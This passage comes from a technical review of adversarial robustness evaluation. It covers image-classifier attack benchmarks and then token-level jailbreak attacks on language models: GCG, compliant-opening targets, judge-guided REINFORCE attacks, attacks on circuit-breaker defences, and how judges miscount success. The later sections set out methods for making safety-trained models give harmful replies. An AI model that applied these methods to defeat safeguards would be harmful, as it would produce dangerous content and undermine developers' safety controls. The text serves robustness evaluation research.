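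The analysis of the misses used a single random start per image, so restarts would probably have closed part of the gap. MNIST networks also tend to need more restarts than CIFAR-10 networks, and training a network to be provably robust may affect its loss surface differently from other training. The ten-point error at ε = 0.4 is therefore a poor estimate of the error in a modern CIFAR-10 evaluation. On the small RobustBench network mentioned at the start, proven robustness and robustness measured under attack differ by only 0.4 points.

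### How far exact methods reach

A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a solver will finish within its time limit. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, yet the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 8/255, the network's robust accuracy is between 22.40% and 22.71%, compared with 23.48% under PGD. But this network classifies only 27% of unaltered images correctly, and its training left fewer than 2% of its ReLUs able to change state. An MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs was much harder to verify. About 300 of them could change state, the solver timed out on 16% of images, and the bounds on robust accuracy were 69% and 86%.

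Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, use the on/off patterns of ReLU units to search for adversarial examples instead of proofs. Branch and bound splits the problem by fixing units on or off, and uses bounds on the outcome to decide which branches to explore. According to Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, no verifier could prove the test images safe, and the images had survived both AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts. The method still found adversarial examples that these attacks had missed, and it was faster than solving the whole problem with a general-purpose solver.

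An attack can take half a million gradient steps and still miss an adversarial example that a different kind of search finds. The images tested were those left over from other methods, so the result doesn't show how often this happens on a whole test set. The search is now part of the verification tool α,β-CROWN.

### Scoring attacks against a pool

AttackBench, from Cinà and colleagues, measures each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the 102 tested implementations found for each image. All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection ran on four ImageNet networks. Each implementation used its default settings and could make up to 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counts the queries and saves the best perturbation, which removes the last-point error. Once an attack reaches the query limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero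 gradients, so the code keeps running but makes no further progress.

AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD at about ten values of ε to find the smallest one that works, which it uses as the attack's distance. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success, then narrows the range between failure and success. This leaves about 200 queries for each run, or 100 ordinary gradient steps.

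The score compares curves of robust accuracy against ε. Let ρ₀ be the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ the budget at which the pool's best results bring accuracy to zero. If A is the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the curve from the pool's best results, then

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 1 if it matches the pool's best distance on every image, and 0 if it breaks nothing below ε₀.

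The area under a curve is the average distance, with each distance capped at ε₀. Suppose the pool's best distances for three images are 2, 4 and 6, in brightness steps, and one attack finds 3, 4 and 9. Here ε₀ is 6, the averages are 4 and 4.33, and the attack scores (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4) = 83%. If the third image had a best distance of 12 and the attack found 15, the same miss on the first image would give a score of 94%. The most robust image in the test set sets ε₀, so one outlier can push every score towards 100%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between attacks' scores near 100% can therefore hide larger differences at a particular budget.

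Targeted APGD ranked first under the max-norm on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ordinary APGD scored 97.5% and FGSM scored 62.9%. DDN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately, ranked first under the Euclidean norm. None of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size. All of them scored below 100% because other attacks sometimes found smaller perturbations.

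Averaging over networks can hide an almost complete failure. The original FAB code scored over 95% on two of the CIFAR-10 networks under the max-norm, but 0.8% on k-winners-take-all. Scores on that network are also doubtful because they are measured against a pool that contains only gradient-based attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-free Square Attack was much stronger than APGD on this network. APGD scored up to 95.8% there, so it came close to the best gradient attack, which may itself have been poor.

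### One attack, several implementations

APGD's low score in the ART library, mentioned earlier, was one of several large gaps between implementations. The default settings differed in each case below.

| APGD on | Better code | Worse code | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sum of changes | original, 90.9% | ART, 26% | one start or five |
| ImageNet, Euclidean | AdvLib, 95.9% | original, 36.2% | DLR or cross-entropy |
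| ImageNet, max-norm | AdvLib, 97.0% | original, 39.1% | DLR or cross-entropy |

The query limit partly explains the gap in the first row. The ART version ran five starts at each value of ε, so it used up its 2,000 queries before it could try smaller values. An evaluator who ran it at a single ε with enough queries might not see this gap.

The loss function is a less convincing explanation for the other two rows. The original code scored 97.5% under the max-norm on CIFAR-10 with the same default loss, and cross-entropy usually lowers the score by only a few points on ordinary robust networks. Running both versions with the same loss on ImageNet would show whether something else differs. The cause is clearer for some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which compute the gradients of two logits separately and so need two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

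Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three:

- The original code of BB, a minimum-norm attack that follows the decision boundary, crashes unless every image in a batch starts out misclassified.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails with an indexing error if a label equals the number of classes.
- A Foolbox version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, can crash during projection when the budget limits how many values may change.

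A poor default setting is more likely than a crash to affect published results, because the evaluator will notice a crash, whereas a poor setting still produces a plausible number.

### Buying attacks with a fixed number of queries

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ask which combination of attacks comes closest to a pool's best results for a given number of queries. If d_a(x) is the distance that attack a finds for input x, the best known distance is

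d*(x) = min over all a in the pool of d_a(x)

They call the resulting curve of robust accuracy the attack frontier, and score a combination of attacks with the same optimality formula as AttackBench.

The pool consists of minimum-norm attacks, including the researchers' own version of APGD, which raises or lowers ε for each image during the run depending on whether the attack has just succeeded. Each attack can have an ordinary first run, up to five random restarts if it supports them, and runs aimed at each of the nine most probable wrong classes. Each run uses at most 1,000 queries.

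A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly buys more queries for one run, in blocks of 100. It picks the purchase with the largest

(increase in average optimality) / (queries added)

For example, it ranks a gain of 1 point for 200 queries above a gain of 1.5 points for 500. Scionis and colleagues built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The table shows how the algorithm divided its queries among the three kinds of run.

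| Norm | Total | First runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | 4,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Max-norm | 12,000 | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |
| Euclidean | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Euclidean | 12,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| Sum of changes | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Sum of changes | 12,000 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| Number of changed values | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0 |
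| Number of changed values | 12,000 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |

Under the first three norms, the algorithm selected APGD with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses at every budget, which fits the earlier evidence that the two losses fail on different inputs. It often stopped a first run early, after 600 or 700 queries, and used the remaining queries for restarts.

Surprisingly, there are almost no targeted runs under the max-norm, even though targeting beat restarts on nearly all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in Croce and Hein's tests. This may be because the algorithm can't give a less probable class more queries than a more probable one, so it has to target the likeliest wrong class first. That run probably repeats much of what an untargeted run has already found, and its small gain can keep the algorithm from going on to less probable classes that would be more useful to target.

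### Is the combination better than AutoAttack?

The next table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns use the usual budget for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for the max-norm on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, combination | Matches or beats AutoAttack on optimality | Matches or beats it at the customary ε | Mean accuracy difference at that ε |
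|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Euclidean | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Max-norm | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The optimality comparison favours the combination because the pool of attacks that defines the frontier includes the combination's own attacks but not AutoAttack. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than any attack in the pool, its own score improves, but the frontier doesn't move and the combination's score doesn't fall. Including the researchers' version of APGD is less of a problem, because the perturbations it finds are real. Adding AutoAttack's results to the frontier would make the comparison fairer.

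The other feature is how Scionis and colleagues drew AutoAttack's curve. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't return a distance, so they ran it at ten values of ε and joined the points with straight lines. The true curve tends to fall below these lines as accuracy levels off towards zero, and where it does, the lines overstate the area under the curve and lower AutoAttack's score. The average difference under the max-norm is only about 0.3 points, so a small error could change several of the ten wins. Scoring the combination from the same ten points would show how large the error is.

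The comparison at a single ε does not depend on the pool or the interpolation. It supports the combination's advantage under the Euclidean norm, where the combination reduced accuracy on one ImageNet network to 15.5% and AutoAttack reduced it to 20.3%. Under the max-norm, however, AutoAttack was strictly better on eight of the 13 networks, tied on four and was worse on one. Most of these differences are one to five images out of 1,000. Scionis and colleagues note that their algorithm is at a disadvantage at any one budget because it optimizes the whole curve.

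AutoAttack also needs fewer queries to measure robustness at a single ε, since it drops each image once an attack breaks it. Under the max-norm, it averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, depending on the network. The combination uses up to 12,000 but gives a result for every ε, whereas AutoAttack would need a separate run for each one. For a max-norm leaderboard at 8/255, the results give little reason to replace AutoAttack.

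The tests also reveal little about unusual defences. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of gradient-based attacks can't faithfully evaluate models that mask their gradients. And if all the attacks in a pool start in the wrong direction on the same image, as gradient descent did in the solver experiments, a combination can score 99% and still miss the true minimum by a wide margin. Running such a pool on networks small enough for a solver would show how often this happens.

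### Rankings that depend on ε

Comparing networks by accuracy across all perturbation budgets can reverse a ranking based on one budget. On CIFAR-10 under the Euclidean norm, one network in the study kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, while another, trained against three norms at once, kept 58.9%. The second network was more accurate at larger budgets, and the area under its whole accuracy curve was slightly larger.

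When Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under the max-norm. Some of this movement is expected. As ε approaches zero, the networks are ranked by ordinary accuracy, and at very large budgets their accuracies are all so close to zero that a few images can move a network several places. Under the max-norm, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks change order beyond the customary ε.

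They propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing an ε. For a fixed norm and dataset, this ranks them by the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found, with zero for images the network already gets wrong. The average gives every unit of distance equal weight, so moving one image's nearest error from 10/255 to 20/255 counts as much as moving ten images' errors from 2/255 to 3/255. If an attacker can change pixels by at most 8/255, the first improvement doesn't matter, and accuracy at 8/255 remains the relevant figure.

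The curves are also useful for rejecting a weak defence early. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new defence after 4,000 queries is already below an established one's result after 12,000, it will also rank lower in the full 12,000-query evaluation. The true order could still differ, because the established defence's curve is only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it.

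## The objective in token-level attacks on language models

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the highest logit belongs to a wrong class, which an evaluator can check immediately. Attacks on language models can't be checked this way. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker who wants help with a harmful request succeeds only if the reply as a whole provides it. Attacks on language models therefore also optimize a surrogate objective, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

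The permitted set also changes, because an attacker can't move a token by a small amount, only replace it with another. A common threat model lets the attacker append 20 tokens to a request, which gives about 10^90 possible suffixes for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no agreed measure of how hard a language model is to break, comparable to ε for images. Researchers mostly rank models by how well they withstand existing attacks, so a weakness that these attacks share can distort the whole ranking.

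Most of them do share an objective. Let q be the request, s the suffix and t₁, …, t_n the tokens of a fixed compliant opening, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The affirmative-response objective is to minimize

L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_n | q, s) = −Σ_i log p(t_i | q, s, t₁, …, t_{i−1})

The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known attack that uses this loss. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower it. The attack then computes the actual loss for a sample of promising swaps and keeps the best one. GCG therefore uses the loss both to propose candidates and to choose among them, and often also to select the prompt it finally returns.

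### Equal losses, different replies

The loss adds up over tokens, but the first token matters most because every later token depends on it. Suppose the opening has 20 tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.99. Another gives every token a probability of 0.787. The loss is about 4.8 in both cases. If the model always outputs its most probable token (greedy decoding), the second suffix produces the whole opening. With the first suffix, the reply starts with some other token, quite possibly the first word of a refusal.

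Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, blame this effect for many of GCG's failures. They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured how often each one worked. The most successful suffix overall did not have the lowest loss, and neither did the most successful one from the last step. To fix this, they give the first few tokens more weight.

### A compliant opening and a harmless reply

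Reweighting the tokens can't help if the model produces the opening and then says nothing harmful. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, point out that the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin with it, including the harmless ones. If p_o is the probability of the opening, then

P(harmful) = p_o · P(harmful | opening) + (1 − p_o) · P(harmful | any other start)

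The usual loss depends only on p_o, so it is lower for a prompt with p_o = 0.9 than for one with p_o = 0.3. This is true even if the replies that follow the opening are harmful 10% of the time for the first prompt and 80% for the second. In that case, the first term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% for the first prompt and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% for the second.

Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks with 50 harmful requests on four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2) and labelled every reply by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but its replies usually stopped after the opening or drifted into something harmless, such as a joke or fiction. Attacks that reached a lower loss were refused less often, but more than 80%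 of them still failed because incomplete and unfaithful replies replaced the refusals.

Poor optimization could still have been the cause, so Zhu and colleagues wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves and let the model continue. This sets the loss to zero, as a perfect search would. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than under GCG. In the image attacks described earlier, extra steps could remove the part of the error that came from stopping early, but here an evaluator could run a perfect search and still greatly overestimate the model's safety.

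The forced opening doesn't prove that every low-loss prompt fails, because a prompt can also affect what the model writes after it. Beyer and colleagues make the related point that many prompts can produce the full opening, and whether the attack works depends on which of them the search algorithm tends to find.

### An opening that doesn't suit the model

Zhu and colleagues identify a second fault, which is that a fixed opening may be unnatural for a particular model. Llama-3 typically starts a compliant reply with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When they removed "Sure" from the target and ran GCG again, the loss was consistently lower. The evidence that this improved the attack's success rate is weaker, since they report higher rates in the text but describe them as unchanged or slightly better in the plot's caption.

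Beyer and colleagues tested the "Sure, here's" opening on a harmless request for a blog post. The losses varied widely between models, which suggests that the opening doesn't suit them all equally. They were extremely high for several models with extra safety training, probably because that training used openings of the same form. Such a model can resist GCG simply because it is unlikely to produce one phrase. R2D2, a model trained against GCG, resisted other attacks with the same targets fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt without relying heavily on a fixed opening. Even for ordinary models, success with one target varies greatly. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), a fixed-target variant of GCG succeeded on 89% of requests against the model Vicuna and 15% against Llama-3.

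Omitting a single token can make the target unnatural. Llama-2 begins its replies with a space token, which standard GCG code leaves out of the target. *PAL* (2024) reports that including it raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 56% to 80%. Beyer and colleagues found a similar difference, 63% without the token and 91% with it after 250 steps on 100 requests, when they counted a request as broken if any prompt found during the attack worked.

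### Changing only the target text

Zhu and colleagues' remedy keeps the form of the loss but chooses the opening separately for each model and request. A good opening has to meet two criteria, which often conflict. When forced, it should lead to a harmful reply with high probability, and it should already be fairly probable before the attack starts. Longer openings tend to do better on the first criterion and worse on the second. The attack may also aim for any of several openings at once, by minimizing

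−log Σ_k p(opening k | prompt)

The table compares the usual opening with a single selected opening. GCG optimized either a suffix or the whole prompt, and each figure is the average of four runs on 50 requests.

| Model | 20-token suffix | 40-token suffix | Whole 40-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0% → 24.0% | 26.1% → 38.6% | 42.1% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3 | 12.8% → 54.6% | 16.4% → 69.7% | 14.1% → 79.5% |
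| Llama-3.1 | 16.8% → 45.0% | 16.5% → 53.5% | 47.0% → 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2% → 42.0% | 9.5% → 51.0% | 7.4% → 51.2% |

The paper's two headline results for Llama-3 come from different experiments. The rise from 16% to 70% is for a 40-token suffix. In that experiment, using four openings at once did about as well (70.0%) as using the single one in the table. The rise from 14% to 80% is for an attack that wrote the whole prompt. In both cases, the model and the search stayed the same and only the target text changed.

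The first two columns also show that the loss can be misleading. A longer suffix gives the search more freedom and led to a lower loss with either kind of target. But success on the three newer models changed by less than 4 points with the usual opening, while it rose by 8 to 15 points with the selected opening.

The experiment used the same judge, a prompted Llama-3.1 model, to help select the openings and to score the final replies, so the selection might favour openings that this judge scores too highly. Zhu and colleagues rescored the whole-prompt results with three other judges. The increase on Llama-3 was between 44 and 70 points with those judges, compared with 65 with their own. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the choice of judge, unless all four make the same mistakes.

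### How judges miscount

Judges may share mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used their 800 hand labels to test the judges from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongReject, three widely used test suites for such attacks. About 10% of the attacks on Gemma-2 had succeeded, but estimates from existing judges were as high as nearly 40%.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels, all models | Agreement on Gemma-2 |
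|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.6% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| StrongReject | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 91.8% | 86.0% |

None of the judges labeled a direct refusal as a success. Their false positives were incomplete or unfaithful replies, which are more common in newer models. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these judges were developed using replies from older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

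Many early studies used a simpler scoring rule that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Zhou and colleagues explain that checking only the first 32 tokens misses later refusals, while checking 512 can count a harmful reply as a refusal because of a disclaimer near the end.

For a deterministic image classifier, robustness measured with a valid attack is an upper bound on true robustness. This may not hold for a language model if the judge counts harmless replies as successful attacks, because those errors can push measured robustness below its true value.

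A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models, because the errors differ from one model to another. Beyer and colleagues used the HarmBench and StrongReject judges to score 5.27 million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongReject consistently reported lower success rates, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. This comparison doesn't show which judge is right, but human labels were available in another case. An automated judge had scored OpenAI's o1 as safe on about 87.5% of 313 harmful requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 78.9%, according to values Beyer and colleagues read off a chart. Human reviewers put the two at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

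### Optimizing the judge's verdict directly

If a judge decides what counts as success, an attack could optimize its verdict instead of the probability of an opening. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, let R(y) be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for a reply y, and maximize the expected score over all replies that the model might give to a prompt x:

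J(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · R(y)

If R(y) is the true probability that y is harmful, J(x) is the probability that the prompt x produces a harmful reply.

The sum has far too many terms to compute, but its gradient can be estimated from samples. The judge sees the original request and not the attacker's changes to it, so R(y) doesn't depend on x, and only P(y | x) has to be differentiated. Since ∇P = P · ∇log P,

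∇J(x) = Σ_y R(y) ∇P(y | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) R(y) ∇log P(y | x)

The last expression is the average of R(y) ∇log P(y | x) over replies sampled from the model. An attack can therefore generate a few replies, score them with the judge, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. This method, known as REINFORCE in reinforcement learning, does not need a gradient through the judge.

The usual loss is a special case. If a crude judge scores every reply that starts with the fixed opening 1 and all others 0, J(x) is the probability of the opening, and the prompt that maximizes it also minimizes the usual loss. Geisler and colleagues describe the same relationship in terms of samples. If the attack uses the fixed opening as its only sample and scores it 1, the gradient estimate reduces to ∇log P(opening | x), which is the usual gradient with its sign reversed.

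To reduce noise, they compare each of K replies with the average score of the others:

∇J(x) ≈ Σ_i [R(y_i) − average of R(y_j) over j ≠ i] · ∇log P(y_i | x)

If four replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. The attack therefore moves towards the first reply and away from the rest. If all the scores are equal, every weight is zero, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to keep the attack moving.

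With the other GCG settings unchanged, the new objective raised the attack success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 32% to 56% on Llama-2, from 35% to 73% on Llama-3 and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. Most of the benefit came from choosing better among candidate token swaps. Even random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the new objective was used to choose among them.

### From 2% to 50%

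Their most striking result is for Llama-3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. The abstract reports a rise in attack success from 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different requests. The 2% is for the full set, while the 50% is only for requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the new attack started from the harmful replies that attack had produced. On the full set, starting from the usual opening, the new objective reached 23%.

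Geisler and colleagues also combined their objective with Zhu and colleagues' selected openings, which separates the two changes.

| Objective and opening | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, usual opening | 35% | 2% |
| Usual loss, selected opening | 70% | 14% |
| Expected score, usual opening | 73% | 23% |
| Expected score, selected opening | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better opening raises the success rate nearly as much as the new objective does, but on the defended model neither change alone raises it even halfway to the rate they reach together. An evaluator who used only the usual attack would conclude that circuit breakers cut the success rate from 35% to 2%. Against the strongest attack in the table, they cut it from 81% to 48%, still a substantial reduction.

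### Cost, noise and the judge's mistakes

The new objective makes each step slower. An ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds on one high-end processor. A step with the new objective took 2.6 seconds when the replies were short and harmless and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, mainly because the attack had to evaluate every candidate swap on up to 128 tokens of several replies. Geisler and colleagues still found that the new objective beat ordinary GCG on Llama-3 for most running times, even when GCG could take 5,000 steps. Selecting openings takes about another five minutes per request on two such processors.

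Noise from random sampling is a more serious problem. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, four independent samples include at least one harmful reply only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, the attack gets examples of replies to avoid but no harmful reply to aim for. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four replies, only one of them random: the usual opening with a continuation, the model's greedy reply, a random reply, and the most probable harmful reply found so far.

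In their tests on Llama-3, adding a random reply to the usual opening left the attack's success rate at about 35%. Including the stored harmful reply raised it to 56%, and the greedy reply brought it to 73%. The estimate is therefore biased towards replies the attack already has, and part of the gain comes from including these replies, not from the expected-score formula. The attack also still uses the fixed opening as a starting point.

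Another objection is that an attack guided by a judge can find replies that the judge wrongly labels as harmful. In the GCG experiments, the HarmBench judge both guided the attack and scored the results. Geisler and colleagues also ran a version of PGD for text, guided by a smaller judge and scored by the larger one. The table compares the two judges' verdicts on replies cut off at 128 tokens.

| Model | Usual loss, guiding judge | Usual loss, second judge | Expected score, guiding judge | Expected score, second judge |
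|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66% | 58% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52% | 54% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama-3 | 59% | 55% | 60% | 48% |

On the smaller Gemma model, the new objective led by 30 points under the guiding judge but by only 12 under the second judge, and on Llama-3 its advantage disappeared under the second judge. When the second judge graded up to 512 tokens, the new objective led again on all three models, by 12 to 30 points. So some of the measured gain comes from overfitting to the guiding judge, but much of it remains under the second.

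This matters for the circuit-breaker result, which only one judge scored. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often stutters late in its replies, and Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges produced more false alarms on circuit-breaker models than on others. But Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of replies. Having people label all the successful attacks on the defended model would give a more reliable figure.

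A defender can also deliberately mislead the judge. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that answers attacks with harmless replies designed to look successful to the attacker's judge, so that the search stops or goes in the wrong direction. An evaluation with the same judge would report many false successes against such a model.

### Losses that keep the fixed opening

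Several cheaper alternatives add a term to the usual loss or replace part of it, and don't need a judge at every step. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for refusals, which are more predictable than harmful replies:

L = L_opening + α · L_refusal

The attack's loss penalizes each token of a stock refusal phrase by −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The more obvious choice, log p, falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the attack could keep lowering its loss by making an already unlikely refusal even less likely. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers log p by 4.6 but lowers −log(1 − p) by only 0.01.

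Xu and colleagues penalize refusals that come after the opening, which addresses the first fault more directly. Once the model's reply begins with something close to the target, their attack switches to penalizing whatever harmless continuation the model currently gives:

L = −log p(opening | prompt) + β · log p(current continuation | prompt, opening)

This loss pushes the model away from one harmless reply without specifying a harmful one, so the model may move to another harmless reply. Its penalty is also unlimited, which Zhou and colleagues avoid. Xu and colleagues report 100% success on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, compared with 98%, 54% and 92% for GCG. These results are weak evidence about the loss itself, because their attack also chooses tokens differently and an earlier GCG variant with other target texts also reached 100% on all three models.

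A distillation loss replaces the fixed opening with the behaviour of a teacher, a copy of the model from which someone has removed the safety training. At each position, the attack minimizes the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

Σ_v p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_model(v) )

If the teacher puts all its probability on a single token, this reduces to −log p_model of that token, so the usual loss is again a special case. Zhu and colleagues caution that there may be no prompt that makes the model match its teacher, and that a teacher with varied replies requires many samples.

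The margin loss from image attacks also has a version for tokens. For each target token t_i, *PAL* uses

max(0, max_{v≠t_i} z_v − z_{t_i})

which is zero once the target token has the highest logit. It would distinguish the two suffixes in the earlier 20-token example, because it is zero for the one that produces the opening under greedy decoding and positive for the other. But it takes no account of what follows the opening.

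*PAL* reports that the margin loss works better than cross-entropy on language models, but a controlled comparison doesn't confirm this. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked Google's Gemma-3 with one search algorithm and changed one element at a time. They optimized each suffix for one of 15 requests, with three random seeds, and then measured how well it worked on 100 others. The margin loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy, and an added term that steers the model's internal activations away from refusal did only slightly better. Replacing the target text with a reply from a jailbroken copy of the model, or matching that copy's logits, raised the median score by more than half. On this model, the choice of target mattered more than the form of the loss. The test measured transfer to new requests, so the margin loss could still help on the request for which the suffix is optimized.

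An attack that seeks one suffix for many requests also has to combine their losses. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that the average is a poor choice, because a request still contributes to the loss after the attack has succeeded on it. They add the average over only the hardest requests:

L_hard = average loss over the share h of requests with the highest loss

Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four requests, and another has 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The first has the lower average, 0.9 against 1.0. With h = 1/4, only the highest loss counts, so the second is better, at 1.1 against 3.0. But if the attack succeeds whenever the loss is below 0.5, the first suffix succeeds on three requests and the second on none. Xiao and colleagues therefore also require a suffix to bring nearly as many requests below a loss threshold as the best suffix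 does.

The full method raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%, but it also searches more broadly than GCG. A version with the same broad search that picked its final suffix by average loss reached 55.0%. The selection rule therefore accounts for about 24 points of the gain, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tail loss from that of the threshold requirement.

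### When a better score means a stronger attack

In their 2020 work on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues required a loss function to be consistent, which Geisler and colleagues quote as meaning that higher values result in strictly stronger attacks. For an attack that maximizes an objective J, this means

J(a) > J(b) implies P(success | a) > P(success | b)

With three or more classes, the cross-entropy loss for images can be higher on a correctly classified input than on a misclassified one, as the earlier logit examples showed, but an evaluator can check every point for misclassification with almost no extra computation. The affirmative-response objective is a less reliable measure of success, since the reply is often harmless even when the objective's score is perfect, and checking requires a full reply and a judge.

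The expected score is consistent by definition if the judge is always right. If the judge makes mistakes, the weaker attack can have the higher expected score. Suppose 20% of one prompt's replies are harmful, and the judge scores all of its replies correctly. Only 10% of a second prompt's replies are harmful, but a further 30% are harmless replies that the judge marks as harmful. The first prompt then has an expected score of 0.2 and the second 0.4.

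Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate isn't strictly consistent either. Its weights depend on how the sampled replies' scores compare, so if every score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the weights in the basic formula would stay at zero even though the attack had become much stronger. They therefore choose the final prompt using a modified score, which includes a large penalty if the model's greedy reply is still harmless.

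Beyer and colleagues doubt that a fully consistent loss is feasible for models that generate text, but they urge researchers to optimize success more directly. An inconsistent loss can still be useful for comparing search algorithms. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 algorithms on four models by the loss they reached, and the order closely matched the ranking by judged success, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Because all 14 used the same kind of target, the loss ranking shows which algorithm searches best for a given opening, but not how many harmful replies they all missed because the opening was a poor choice.

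## Search effort, sampling and aggregation in attacks on language models

In ordinary use, a language model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful reply the next. The evaluator therefore also has to choose how many replies to read per prompt. Many published success rates can't be compared because they are based on different numbers of replies.

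### One reply or many

Suppose that, under random sampling, a model refuses a prompt 97% of the time and gives a harmful reply 2% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, so an evaluator who reads one greedy reply records a failed attack. The chance of at least one harmful reply among N random samples is 1 − 0.98^N.

| Replies read | 1, greedy | 1, sampled | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
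| Chance of a harmful reply | 0% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

In their position paper on evaluation, Beyer and colleagues distinguish single-trial from many-trial attacks. A single-trial attack, such as GCG in its usual form, optimizes one prompt and tests it on one greedily decoded reply. A many-trial attack, such as PAIR, tests many replies and counts as successful if any of them is harmful. The single-trial success rate measures how reliably a finished prompt works, while the many-trial rate measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. The relevant rate depends on the threat model, since a provider may notice and block a long series of similar requests.

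Unless the software excludes improbable tokens, every possible reply has some probability, so the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in N trials approaches 100% as N grows. A success rate therefore needs a stated N, just as robust accuracy needs a stated ε.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a comparison in which one attack got far more tries than the other. A paper had reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 31% for GCG and 89% for a method that only varies the sampling settings. GCG got one reply per request, while the other method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once with 98% probability. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search.

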